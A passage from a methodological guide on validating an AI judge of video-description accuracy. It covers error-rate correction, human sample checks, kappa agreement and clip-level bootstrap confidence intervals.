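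The judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the description. Suppose the judge catches only 60 percent of the errors made by a model from its own family. If that model makes 20 false claims in 100, the judge will flag 12 of them and wrongly flag 8 true claims, so its total of 20 will match the real number of errors. Adjusting that total with the usual catch rate of 80 percent would lower it to about 14. Scorers who compare models should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model.

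#### A correction that needs no catch rate

Another method is to have people check a random sample of the claims that the judge flagged and a random sample of those it accepted. In the example, they would find that about two-thirds of the flagged claims and 5 percent of the accepted ones were false:

true rate = 24% × 16/24 + 76% × 4/76 = 20%

Having people check samples from the descriptions being scored is often the more practical choice because the scorer doesn't have to assume that error rates from another test still apply. However, people have to check new samples for every set of descriptions.

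Neither method corrects the individual verdicts. The scorer would know that about eight of the 24 flagged claims were true, but not which eight, so a person still has to check each flagged claim before anyone deletes or changes it.

### How to validate a judge

A scorer should begin by choosing clips like those the product will handle. In the study by Khedia and colleagues, reviewers accepted 54.5 percent of overviews of domestic scenes but 72.6 percent of overviews of people's activities, so results from one kind of footage may not apply to another. For a home camera, the sample should include night recordings, empty scenes and partly hidden visitors. It should also include descriptions from every model the scorer wants to compare.

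Two people should then check each claim without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's. They need the same choices as the judge: supported, contradicted or cannot tell. A third person can settle disagreements, but the scorer should keep the original answers, because they show how difficult the task was. If two people agree on only 86 percent of the claims, a judge that disagrees with one of them on 14 percent may be doing as well as a person could.

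The scorer should calculate agreement for each type of claim, since people may agree almost perfectly about whether a dog is present and much less often about whether a man is behind a van. A simple percentage can be misleading when most claims are true. Suppose two people check 100 claims. They both call 87 supported and 5 unsupported, and they disagree on 8, with each person alone rejecting 4. They agree on 92 percent, but each rejected only 9 claims, so they would have agreed on about 84 percent by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

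kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is about 0.51, much less impressive than 92 percent. With only nine rejections each, a few different answers would change it a lot, so the scorer should report the counts as well.

Next, the scorer compares the judge with the settled labels and reports, for each type, the share of false claims the judge missed and the share of true claims it wrongly flagged. The number of false claims limits the precision of the miss rate. If the judge catches 16 of 20 false claims, its catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 56 to 94 percent. If it catches 160 of 200, the interval is about 74 to 85 percent. Finding 200 false claims may require checking 1,000 or more claims, so planted errors are useful for types that rarely occur. The scorer should report results on planted and real errors separately.

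Any adjustments to the prompt, frame sampling or cut-off should be made on clips that are not in the final test. Chen and colleagues set the detectors' cut-offs on videos kept separate from the test. If the scorer keeps changing the prompt until the judge does well on the test clips, the results will overstate how well the judge works. A new version of the judge's model also needs a new test, even if the prompt stays the same.

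Those intervals of 56 to 94 and 74 to 85 percent assume that the claims are independent, but claims about the same clip are not. In a dark clip, a judge may get every claim wrong for the same reason. Khedia and colleagues found strong clustering of this kind in reviewers' verdicts on captions. Among 250 captions with four windows, reviewers rejected all four windows in 34 captions, compared with about four expected if errors were independent.

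The scorer should calculate the confidence interval for the error rate by resampling whole clips. If the test has 200 clips, a program draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate from all the claims in those clips. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Chen and colleagues used this method with their 436 videos and obtained an interval of 31.3 to 38.0 percent for FIFA's score of 34.6. When comparing two describing models on the same clips, the scorer should calculate the difference between them in each resample, because a difficult clip affects both models.
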